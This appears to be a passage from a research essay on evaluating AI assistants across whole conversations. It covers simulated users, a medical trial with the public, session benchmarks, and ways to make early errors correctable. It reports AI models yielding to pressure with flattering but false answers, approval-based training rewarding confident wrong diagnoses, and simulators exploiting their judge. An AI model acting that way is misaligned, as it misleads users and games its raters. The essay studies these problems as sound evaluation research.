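An evaluator can also score the evidence that the user considered. Specialists list the strongest findings on each side beforehand, and the evaluator checks which of them the user came across and can explain afterwards. In the man's case, the evaluator would check whether he learned that his tablet can cause a cough, and could do so before anyone knows what caused his. But people and models can find good evidence and misjudge it, as MiniMax M2.5 often did in Xiao and Yu's experiments.

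For disputes about values, the evaluator can check whether the user encountered every position that informed people still defend and whether the user can describe each one in terms its supporters would accept. The weak point is the list of positions, which builds in the evaluator's own opinion if it is too short and gives refuted claims the same standing as serious ones if it is too long.

It is also possible to look for inconsistency, which needs no answer key. BayesBench includes 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Models that discussed the quarrel with a simulated version of the poster thought the poster less likely to be at fault than when they only read the same facts. The facts didn't change, so an evaluator can see the bias without deciding who was right. (Whether the poster sounded apologetic or defensive had no significant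 effect on the final verdict.)

Paired branches can also measure how much the first reply affects what users end up believing. The evaluator plants a reply that favours a higher minimum wage in one branch and a reply that opposes it in the other. Both are defensible, rather than one being right and the other wrong. If 70% of people support the increase after one reply and 40% after the other, the first reply accounts for the difference of 30 percentage points. A small gap would be reassuring only if the sessions had changed people's minds, because users who ignored the assistant would show no gap either.

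## Testing with people and with simulated users

An evaluator can write the man's first question in advance but not his second, because he asks about antihistamines only if the assistant has told him he has an allergy. A session test therefore needs a user who reacts to the assistant, which can be a paid participant, a simulator, or a real user whose conversation the company has kept.

| | Cost | Realism | Control |
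|---|---|---|---|
| Paid participants | From about a pound a session to far more for long research tasks | Real people, usually with an invented problem | The evaluator can assign the assistant or the first reply at random |
| Simulated users | The price of running the models | Uncertain and hard to check | The evaluator can replay the same session many times |
| Logs of real use | Little, for a company that already has them | Real people with real problems | Almost none |

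Logs are hard to score because users seldom write down what they ended up believing. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) had a model label users' reactions in a large collection of ChatGPT logs. About 85% of the follow-up messages contained neither criticism nor praise. Some products ask users for more information. In *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), who work for the symptom-checker company Infermedica, compared two symptom-checking tools and looked at what care people meant to seek, though this doesn't show whether the advice was right.

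### A trial with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind with members of the public, a British trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each participant imagined being the patient, chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind the choice.

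The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most of this last group used a search engine or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. These participants did no better than the control group at choosing an action, and they did worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which is roughly the difference between a 33% and a 46% success rate.

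The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, well below their score when tested alone, so some information was lost before they answered. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users left out important details in their first message, and only seven of those added symptoms later. The rest was lost afterwards, since at least half of the users whose model had mentioned a relevant condition must have left it out of their final answer. Choosing was hard because the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were right.

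Small differences in wording also affected the advice. In an exchange in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), two users sent GPT-4o very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. The model told one that the cause might be a migraine or tension headache and advised resting in a dark room. It told the other, who had written that the headache came on suddenly and was the worst ever, to go to the emergency room.

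The trial didn't randomise the first reply or measure beliefs after each turn, so it can't isolate the effect of early errors. In two of the 30 conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. In others, users noticed a mistake and steered the conversation away from it.

### The simulated patients did much better

Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient, and ran each scenario ten times with each assistant. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%. An evaluator who ran only the simulation would have greatly overestimated how useful the assistants were.

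The simulation also failed to predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher on choosing an action, and no higher on naming conditions. These estimates are imprecise because each assistant had only ten scenarios. The simulated patients also didn't vary as people do. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

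Models' scores on medical exam questions also predicted their users' results poorly. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about the relevant conditions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

A simulator may still be useful as a first filter. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) recommends simulated patients as a cheap stage before human studies, and used one to compare doctors with models on equal terms. Resident physicians diagnosed 48% of 60 difficult cases, and the models diagnosed 27%. This shows that those models were worse than the residents at questioning a patient, even if the simulated patient wasn't very lifelike.

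### Would newer models help people more?

People took part in the study between August and October 2024, and the three models were well out of date by the time the article appeared in February 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but don't know whether the people using them would also do better.

Newer trials have mixed results, and they mostly involve people with medical training. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked through cases, and those with a model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students know which symptoms to report and can judge the suggestions they get back, the two steps where the British participants lost most of the information. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*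 (2026) followed 46 physicians through 736 decisions without telling them that some of the model's answers were wrong. The physicians were more accurate overall but also relied on some of the wrong answers.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports on a 2025 trial in Kenya that measured outcomes for 9,691 patients whose clinicians worked with or without a model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the model and 2.0% without it, and the difference wasn't significant after adjustment. With so few failures in either group, there wasn't much room for improvement.

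None of these trials gave a current assistant to ordinary people with a health question, so the 34.5% is best read as a figure for 2024. A newer product can also make mistakes when no human users are involved. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which used written cases.

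The British participants had a written description of their symptoms, but real patients have to work out for themselves what to mention. The man with the cough, for example, has to realise that his blood pressure tablet might be relevant. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests start after this step and should check whether an assistant asks the key questions before giving advice. It cites an outpatient study in which the referral letter and the doctor's initial questions were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

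### How a simulated session runs

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested assistants that look things up with software tools. Each of its 2,620 problems starts with a vague request. In one, the user has heard that there's a big game soon and asks when it is. Qwen3-32B, an open model, plays the user and has some details that the assistant doesn't: the NBA, Los Angeles, the Lakers and October.

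At each step, the assistant can use a tool, ask the user a question or give its answer. If it asks a question, the simulator reveals the relevant details. If it answers, the simulator writes a follow-up request that builds on the answer. The session ends after two follow-ups. Like a real user, the simulator never sees the tool results. Before each simulated message goes out, the same model checks it for faults such as repetition or invented facts and rewrites it if necessary. In a separate sample, this process rewrote 42% of the messages, and people preferred the new version in 63% of the pairs they judged.

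Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether each request succeeded. The table gives success rates for five of the nine assistants.

| Model | First request | First follow-up | Second follow-up | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.1% | 64.8% | 64.8% | 37.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.5% | 65.5% | 63.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.6% | 55.9% | 55.5% | 26.0% |
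| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.2% | 51.5% | 49.0% | 24.9% |

All nine did worse on both follow-ups than on the first request. Earlier mistakes may have caused some of the drop, but the judging may have too, because the judge saw only the part of the conversation that belonged to the current request. When an assistant correctly reused something it had looked up earlier, the judge could mistake it for an unsupported claim. Gholami and colleagues acknowledge this and don't know how much of the drop it explains.

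The last column contains better evidence that the turns are connected. If success on each request were independent, Opus 4.8 would complete all three about 34% of the time (0.747 × 0.654 × 0.686), and GPT-OSS-120B about 16%. They completed all three 40% and 25% of the time, so successes and failures each cluster within sessions. An early failure might cause later ones, or some problems might be harder throughout, and only paired branches could rule out the second explanation.

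### Judging the whole conversation

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants support or undermine the people who use them. Because this may become visible only over several turns, the judge receives the complete conversation. The 809 criteria come from 26 benchmarks. The benchmark tests ten models on teenage and adult versions of every scenario, for a total of 48,540 conversations.

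Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user for up to six turns. It receives a persona, a goal and a few moves to make at set points. For example, a learner who can't decide between a design course and a programming course asks the assistant to choose, and at turn three might stress that the enrolment deadline is close. The simulator words each move to suit the conversation. The planned moves made repeated runs more alike. With them, pairs of runs differed 6% of the time in which of the scenario's objectives they covered, compared with 19% without them.

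The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, then decides whether a given behaviour occurred, following rules for cases where the assistant behaves well early but contradicts itself later. Models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of conversations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. They did worst on learning, often doing a student's work instead of helping the student do it.

Expert reviewers rated 81% of a sample of simulated users as somewhat or very realistic, and the majority of experts agreed with the judge in 83% of the cases they reviewed. But they thought 71% of the simulated users put significant or extreme pressure on the assistant, so a harm rate of nearly half doesn't describe everyday use. The models used as simulator and judge were also among the ten tested, which could bias the results in their favour. The scores cover what the assistant did, and a judge with the full transcript of the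 cough session could see that the assistant never corrected itself but would have to guess what the man believed.

### A case for per-turn scores

Simulated sessions take much more work than grading single replies. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found that the two methods rank assistants in largely the same order, so someone choosing an assistant may be able to skip the sessions.

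Researchers built 1,000 test cases from the logs of a widely used Chinese assistant. For each case, a model trained on real users' preferences compared single replies from seven assistants. The researchers also had a simulated user continue each conversation, used the same model to compare the complete conversations, and recorded how often the user's problem was resolved.

| Assistant | Rank on single replies | Rank on whole conversations | Problems resolved |
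|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 1 | 1 | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 2 | 2 | 41.4% |
| Hunyuan-3 | 3 | 5 | 38.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 4 | 34.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 | 37.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 7 | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 6 | 30.7% |

The ranking on single replies correlated at 0.821 with the ranking on whole conversations and at 0.857 with the ranking on problems resolved. The second figure is more convincing, because the same preference model produced both rankings compared in the first, and its biases would affect both. *ToolTurns* also found that ranking its nine assistants by single requests gave almost the same order as ranking them by complete sessions, with a correlation of 0.97, although both rankings used the same judgments.

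With a sample of only seven assistants, a rough 95% interval around 0.821 runs from about 0.2 to 0.97, so the true agreement across assistants in general could be weak. Only 6.8% of the test cases came from factual errors, while most involved replies that were too long, missed the point or left the task unfinished. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about confident false claims, which can leave a user satisfied.

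I still accept per-turn scores for a first comparison between assistants, but they are less useful for estimating how many users will end up wrong or for finding out why. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, ranked in the middle for problems resolved but had the highest share of simulated users who gave up, at 4.7%.

### Would a simulated user anchor?

A simulated user can help measure the harm from an early error only if it is about as slow as a person to give up a false first answer. There are reasons to expect a model to give it up too easily. A model playing the man with the cough probably has knowledge of ACE inhibitors, whatever its instructions. It also reads every reply in full and never gets tired. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), models with extended reasoning matched or beat 50 people at drawing conclusions from evidence, though not at choosing which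 evidence to collect.

A simulator could also hold on too firmly. Models that role-play users tend to be predictable and cooperative, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). A cooperative user accepts the allergy and moves on.

Simulated users' self-ratings can also be misleading. Hong and colleagues had simulated users rate their progress, mood and two other aspects of their experience after each turn. When Hunyuan-3 played the user, none of the four ratings changed after the first turn in 82% of sessions. In a study of beliefs, that would look like extreme anchoring, though the model was probably just repeating its numbers. With other models, the problem almost disappeared when the instructions defined each score and asked for evidence before the rating.

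An evaluator could tell the simulator to believe the first answer, but then the result would only reflect the evaluator's assumption. A better check, which none of these studies did, is to run the same paired branches with a few hundred people and with the simulator, and see whether a wrong first reply does similar harm in both.

In general comparisons, simulated users have not matched real users well. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators gave more positive feedback than people did, and more capable models didn't necessarily simulate people more faithfully. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that tests with simulated users understated assistants' performance on hard shopping tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were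 the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

### Training more realistic simulators

Prompting a model to act like a user doesn't work very well, so some researchers train a model on real conversations instead. Naous and colleagues trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 on about 130,000 ChatGPT logs. Before writing each message, their simulator produces a private assessment of the assistant's last reply, with a thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and a decision on whether to complain.

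In the middle-sized version of the simulator, the score for how closely its wording matched real users' rose from 0.51 with prompting to 0.86 with training, where 1 is a perfect match. Behaviour improved less. The simulator became somewhat better at complaining when real users had, but the largest version became slightly worse at this. The private thoughts in the training data came from another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which inferred them from what users wrote.

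Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, rewarded a small model when a judge couldn't tell its message from the real user's. They capped the reward because a message that the judge finds more human than the real one is probably exploiting the judge. When 360 people tried to pick out the real message, they chose the simulator's 57% of the time in chats and 50% in Reddit discussions. GPT-5, a far more capable model, tended to write long, hedged messages that sounded like an assistant's.

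A simulated user can write like a real person without changing its beliefs as that person would. Hong and colleagues gave simulators examples from 135,915 real follow-up messages, and the wording improved for 11 of 12 models. Signals such as a dislike or a request for a new answer became more realistic for only three of the ten models with complete results. Simulators can learn from chat logs what people type, but the logs rarely contain the beliefs that a session test needs. Those would have to come from experiments in which people report their beliefs along the way.

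### Satisfied users

Studies with real participants need to measure more than whether people liked the assistant, and *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* gives a reason. The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini under four conditions: told to put accuracy first, told to be gently agreeable, told to agree even at the expense of the facts, or given no special instructions. A simulated user then kept challenging its answers to factual questions. Final accuracy was 82% with the accuracy instructions, 60% with no special instructions, 45% for the gently agreeable version and 9% for the most agreeable one. On ordinary exam questions, all four versions scored 53–54%.

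Next, 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. They rated the accurate version significantly less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the version with no special instructions. Yet people changed their opinions at about the same rate with all four. In a separate experiment, 198 people used the assistants for feedback on emails, and the quality of the final emails didn't detectably differ between versions either.

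The researchers measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so the result doesn't prove that people prefer wrong answers. The accurate version may also have had a colder tone. But ranking the four versions by satisfaction would have put the most reliable one last.

### How many sessions it takes

Sessions vary a great deal, so small tests give unreliable results. Suppose 60% of users reach the right answer with the current assistant and a new version raises that to 65%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of sessions needed in each group is then

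$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. With 0.60 and 0.65, $n$ is about 1,470, or 2,940 sessions in total. Halving the improvement to 2.5 points roughly quadruples the number. With 600 responses per group, the British trial could reliably detect differences of about 8 points.

The cost depends mostly on how long a session takes. That trial paid participants £2.25 each for up to two short scenarios. At that rate, 2,940 sessions would cost about £3,600. The same number of half-hour sessions at $20 an hour would cost about $29,000.

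Planting the error greatly reduces the number of sessions needed. Suppose users reach the right answer 70% of the time after a good first reply and 40% after a bad one, and a new version cuts bad first replies from 10% to 5% of sessions. Overall success rises only from 67% to 68.5%, and detecting that increase takes about 15,000 sessions per group. If the evaluator instead assigns the good or bad first reply at random, about 40 sessions per group are enough to detect the harm from a bad reply. The evaluator can then check first replies one at a time to measure how often the assistant makes the error.

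Simulated users make large samples easier to collect and can go through the same session with both assistants. If the two outcomes differ in only 20% of pairs, about 620 pairs are enough to detect the improvement from 60% to 65%. But Seshadri and colleagues found that changing the model that played the user could move an assistant's success rate by up to 9 points, which is more than that improvement. The comparison is still valid if the simulator raises or lowers both assistants' success rates equally. If it suits one assistant's style, running more sessions won't remove the bias and can make the evaluator more confident in the wrong winner.

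## What an assistant can do to keep an inquiry correctable

If a test with paired branches shows that many people who get the wrong first reply still believe in the allergy at the end, the developer can try to make such replies rarer or easier to correct. Most of the remedies also have some drawback in the sessions where the assistant was right.

### Asking before answering

An assistant that holds back its answer has no early mistake to build on. The man with the cough gave his two most important facts at once, but the assistant could still have asked whether he was sneezing or had itchy eyes, since a cough alone is weak evidence of an allergy.

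Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, measured what models gain by waiting to answer. They split 1,035 written cases into pieces and showed them to 11 models one piece at a time. In one version, the model saw the question at the start, was told to wait until it had enough information, and could revise its answer later. In the other, it saw the question only at the end. In the question-first version, more than 55% of first answers still came within two turns.

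The table covers 600 of the cases. The accuracy figures count only the cases that a model answered.

| Model | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question first: never answered | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 94.8% | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 93.2% | 21.7% | 91.2% |
| MedGemma-27B | 73.1% | 76.4% | 50.3% | 75.6% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 38.5% | 68.3% | 0.0% | 79.0% |

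GPT-5-mini's final answers were as good as if it had waited to answer. It replaced a wrong first answer with a right one in 20% of cases, and a right one with a wrong one in 1.7%. This is good evidence that a model can recover from its own early error when new facts arrive at every turn, but the man's questions about dust mites add no new facts. Med42-v2-70B, an older medical model, recovered less well. It had the same facts by the end, but was 11 points less accurate than when the question came last.

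An assistant can wait too long to answer. Claude gave no answer in 22% of cases, so it was right in about 73% of all cases, compared with 94% for GPT-5-mini. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) tested a rule that rejected any answer until the model had asked a minimum number of questions. The models took more turns than the rule required, perhaps because the rejection suggested that they still lacked information.

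An assistant's questions can also make users less careful. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) asked 180 people to make everyday decisions with fixed requirements, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received three replies, two of which broke a requirement. Those who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking and accepted more replies unchanged, including faulty ones. They accepted a fault more often when it concerned something the assistant had asked about.

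So if the assistant asks the man when his cough is worst and then wrongly blames an allergy, he may trust the diagnosis more. (The replies in that group also fitted people's preferences, so the questions alone may not explain the whole effect.)

### Doubts and alternatives in the first answer

Warning people that an AI can be wrong seems to change their opinion of it more than their decisions. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), 384 people saw a structured warning about the risks of AI health answers and 116 didn't. Those who saw the warning reported less trust (2.73 out of 5, against 3.13), but the two groups were about equally confident in their decisions to rely on the answers.

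A more specific approach is to show which parts of an answer are uncertain. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. Each group saw either one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, shading on uncertain words, or nothing extra. Shading made people agree with the model more. Scores for each step lowered people's confidence in their own answers but also made them less likely to search the web or open links. None of the three ways of showing uncertainty reliably improved accuracy.

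Step-by-step scores may therefore lead users to check outside sources less, and checking them is how the man would find a page about lisinopril. *SpanUQ* (2026) describes a related danger, that readers may assume unmarked text is reliable. Some methods estimate uncertainty by asking a model the same thing repeatedly and looking for disagreement, so an error that the model repeats every time gets a low uncertainty score. If the assistant always makes the same mistake about lisinopril, the sentence containing it will look reliable.

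Hedging can also make people less likely to accept correct answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people judged statements from an AI partner that hedged when its own measure of uncertainty was high. Of the statements it hedged, 69% were wrong. The hedges cut people's acceptance of these errors from 57% to 41%, but cut their acceptance of the correct statements from 87% to 49%. For every 100 hedged statements, people accepted about 11 fewer wrong ones and 12 fewer right ones. The differences between the versions with and without hedges weren't statistically significant, so the near tie is only a rough guide. In the version with hedges, people also accepted unhedged errors slightly more often, at 62% compared with 56%.

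The assistant could name another explanation and say what would count against its own, rather than just sounding less sure. In the cough session, it might say that an allergy is possible, that lisinopril can also cause a dry cough, even months after someone starts taking it, and that the allergy would be less likely if allergy tablets didn't help. The man could then search for lisinopril. He would also know before trying the tablets what their failure would suggest, which should make it harder to explain away.

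None of these experiments tested that combination, but showing alternatives has some support beyond the effect of broader answers in the search experiments. In *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), people who saw several possible analyses of a question gave less weight to an AI agent's extreme results than people who saw only one, but they also reported more mental effort. To limit that kind of effort, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes reserving reasons why the AI may be wrong for when the user's trust is high.

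Leaving users to question the assistant's answer themselves is less promising. In a small study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who could ask ChatGPT follow-up questions changed their answers in only 3 of 47 cases.

### Questions that rest on a mistake

By turn two, the man is asking about allergy tablets, and a helpful reply has to address a belief he hasn't stated. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BASIS* with 390 cases in which a user's request follows from a mistaken belief. In one, a program stops because it can't find a package. The user assumes the package is missing and asks the assistant to reinstall it, but the package is already installed and the program is running in the wrong environment.

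Each case has a ten-turn conversation that gives more clues to what the user believes. The researchers first gave models only the request and what the user had seen, and asked for help. They then told the models to work out the user's belief and background and use them in the solution, both with and without the earlier conversation. Another model scored the solutions. The table gives the average score over four subject areas, and higher scores are better.

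| Model | Asked only to help | Told to infer the user's belief | The same, with ten earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.8 | 15.7 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 5.5 | 11.2 | 28.5 |

The instruction helped every model on average. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning didn't have the same effect, since it brought GPT-5.6 Sol to only 26.0. The conversation helped even more, but the models received it only together with the instruction, so the results don't show how well they would use the conversation without the instruction.

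Weaker replies often tried to fix a problem within the user's approach when the approach itself was mistaken. One cook tried to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water as if it were a stock cube. The model InternLM suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to help it mix, while GPT-5 explained that the paste didn't belong in the pot. Ruan and colleagues call replies like InternLM's *premise-blind repair*, and advice on what to take when allergy tablets fail is another example. In logs of real coding sessions, they judged 47% of users' instructions incomplete or incorrect, and the agents recognised the problem and adapted in only 19% of those cases.

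Models often have the knowledge to correct a false premise but don't use it. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 300 false claims, first alone and then inside a routine task. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the claims when they stood alone and 10% inside a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 99% and 68%. These results probably overstate the everyday problem, because the tasks discouraged unrequested comments. Each claim also appeared in up to ten tasks, and failing to correct it in one of them was apparently enough to count against the model.

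An assistant that checks every premise would wrongly reject some true ones. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that methods that catch more false premises also reject more true ones. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 96% of the false premises but accepted only 31% of the true ones.

The researchers read 100 real questions to chatbots and found false premises in about 13%. They therefore scored each method as

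$$V = 0.13\,V_F + 0.87\,V_T,$$

where $V_F$ is its score on questions with a false premise and $V_T$ its score on the rest. Answering normally came out best. To be worthwhile, a method must gain 6.7 points on false-premise questions for every point it loses on ordinary ones.

But false premises aren't spread evenly across sessions. After the wrong first reply, all four of the man's remaining questions rest on a false premise. If half the questions have a false premise, a method needs to gain only one point on those questions for each point it loses on the others to break even. An assistant might therefore do better to recheck the few earlier claims that its next answer depends on than to challenge every question.

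### Finding the turn that went wrong

Once something has clearly gone wrong, the assistant has to work out which earlier step to revise. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents a method for this called Loci. Suppose an assistant has noted that a traveller wants a direct flight for under £100, leaving before 6 p.m., when she actually said "not before 6 p.m." She rejects the only flight that matches the assistant's notes because it leaves too early.

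Loci works through the other flights she might want and identifies which notes would have to be wrong in each case. The suspicion attached to note $i$ is

$$c_i = \sum_x b(x)\,[1-\ell_i(x)],$$

where $b(x)$ is the probability that she wants flight $x$, and $\ell_i(x)$ is 1 if that flight fits the note and 0 if it doesn't. Say three flights remain and are equally likely. Two leave in the evening but otherwise fit, and the third costs £120 but otherwise fits. The departure time then gets a score of 2/3, the price 1/3 and the direct flight 0. Loci deletes a note if its score is very high, asks the user about it if the score is moderate, and otherwise carries on.

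In guessing games where Llama 3.1 8B played both the assistant and the user, an assistant using Loci needed an average of 8.1 further interactions to reach the right answer after a wrong guess. It needed about 20 when it instead checked its notes from the latest backwards, and 42 when it started again from scratch. Restarting was much less wasteful in a booking task where the assistant could ask for each requirement again. It took 3.2 interactions, compared with 2.6 for Loci.

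The model was poor at finding its own mistakes. Loci needed 41% fewer interactions than the model's own ranking of what had gone wrong when both methods checked each suspected note with the user.

Loci needs a list of possible answers and a user who rejects a wrong one, and it looks for misunderstandings of the user rather than false facts. Still, the same reasoning could help with the cough. The assistant could list the common causes and check which of its own statements rule out each one. Only its claim about timing rules out lisinopril. When the allergy tablets fail, the other causes become more likely, and so does the possibility that this claim is wrong.

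### Checking in a fresh session

A simpler remedy is to have a model check the work in a new session. The old reply is no longer part of the input, so it can't shift the probabilities of the next one.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of code and text and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. The score combined the share of planted errors a review found with the share of its reported problems that were real. A fresh session that saw only the finished piece scored 28.6%, and a second review in the original session scored 21.7%. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which wasn't significantly worse than the fresh session. Song first reported that the fresh session had a clear advantage over a single review, but withdrew that claim after excluding a run with unverifiable records.

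Even the fresh reviews found only 27% of the errors. A new session also can't help if the model repeats the mistake, as it did with all 81 wrong answers that Tran retested. Any fresh check should happen early, because errors in the pipelines became harder to detect at each stage.

If the man opens a new chat and asks what people take for an allergic cough when the tablets fail, he repeats his mistaken belief that he has an allergy. He would do better to give only the original facts about his tablet and his cough, but someone who is sure he has an allergy has little reason to leave it out. An assistant could run the check in the background with only those facts, and would then have to tell him what it found.

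### Telling the user

Suppose the assistant discovers its mistake at turn five. It could change its answer without mentioning the earlier one:

> A cough that lasts this long can have other causes, including acid reflux, asthma and some blood pressure tablets. It may be worth seeing your doctor.

All of this is true, but the man may assume that "some blood pressure tablets" doesn't include his, because the assistant has already ruled his out. An explicit retraction would deal with that:

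> I was wrong to say in my first reply that lisinopril couldn't be causing your cough because the cough would have started within days. It can start months after the first tablet. I had no good reason to rule lisinopril out, so an allergy is only one possibility. My advice about allergy tablets and dust mites assumed you had an allergy, so I'd hold off on buying anything else for it. I'd ask your doctor whether lisinopril could be the cause, and I wouldn't stop taking it on your own.

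The earlier Bayesian example shows why it helps to name what followed from the error. The man started with even odds on an allergy. The false reply multiplied the odds by 4, and he took each of the next four replies as separate support, multiplying the odds by 1.5 each time. Suppose the new information about lisinopril divides the odds by 4.

| What he does with the earlier replies | His final belief in the allergy |
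|---|---|
| Keeps them all | 0.84 |
| Discards the first | 0.56 |
| Discards the first and the four that rested on it | 0.20 |

Withdrawing only the original claim leaves him slightly in favour of an allergy, because he still counts four replies that depended on it.

Real people don't discard a claim so cleanly, because of the continued influence effect. But corrections rarely make them believe it more, according to the research summarised in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025). *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) adds that people need another explanation to fill the gap left by a withdrawn claim. The retraction should therefore name lisinopril as a possible cause, as well as calling the allergy doubtful.

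Admitting a mistake may also help an assistant keep its users' trust. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people chat with a friendly bot called Drew, which told them something false about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, each person received the correction from Drew, an expert bot or a web page. Belief in the false statement fell by similar amounts in all three groups, between 2.6 and 3.0 points on a seven-point scale. But people who received the correction from Drew rated it more trustworthy, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 4.8 in each of the other groups. They also rated its expertise higher.

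Drew made a mistake in every group, so the experiment can't show whether trust fully recovered. It also didn't test changing an answer without saying so, and nothing else in the conversation depended on the false statement. Users may be less forgiving if they have already acted on a mistake, for example by taking the wrong tablets for two weeks.

Evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest positive predictor of students continuing to use it. But two of the quoted apologies include "You are correct", so at least some seem to follow a student's objection. Students who read closely enough to object may have been more likely to keep using ChatGPT whether or not it apologized.

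Those apologies also point to a risk, because an assistant that retracts a claim whenever someone objects will retract true claims too. *Truth for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) presents a system built to separate good objections from bad ones. It keeps a record of its beliefs and accepts a correction only if its confidence in the old belief is low or a stored document supports the change. It says "I was wrong" only when the record shows an accepted correction.

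With a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the system accepted 44% of true corrections to its recorded beliefs and 15% of false ones. If half of users' corrections are true, about 75% of its retractions would be justified. If only one in ten is true, that falls to about 25%, and most of its retractions would replace a true belief with a false one.

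## Training assistants on the outcome of a session

An assistant has to learn habits such as asking questions before answering, naming alternatives and retracting mistakes. Rewards based on ratings of single replies, like OpenAI's thumbs signal for GPT-4o, discourage these habits because users usually rate a reply before they know whether it was right.

Suppose 80% of users approve of a confident diagnosis, right or wrong, and 60% approve of a reply that names two possible causes and asks a question. Training on approval then favours the confident diagnosis, even if it is often wrong. Adding up the ratings over five turns doesn't help. After the false reply, the advice about tablets and dust mites answers what the man asked, so it earns approval at the usual 80%. The misleading session collects 4.0 approvals on average, and a session that starts cautiously collects 3.8. (In the accuracy–approval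 study, people were also least satisfied with the most accurate assistant.)

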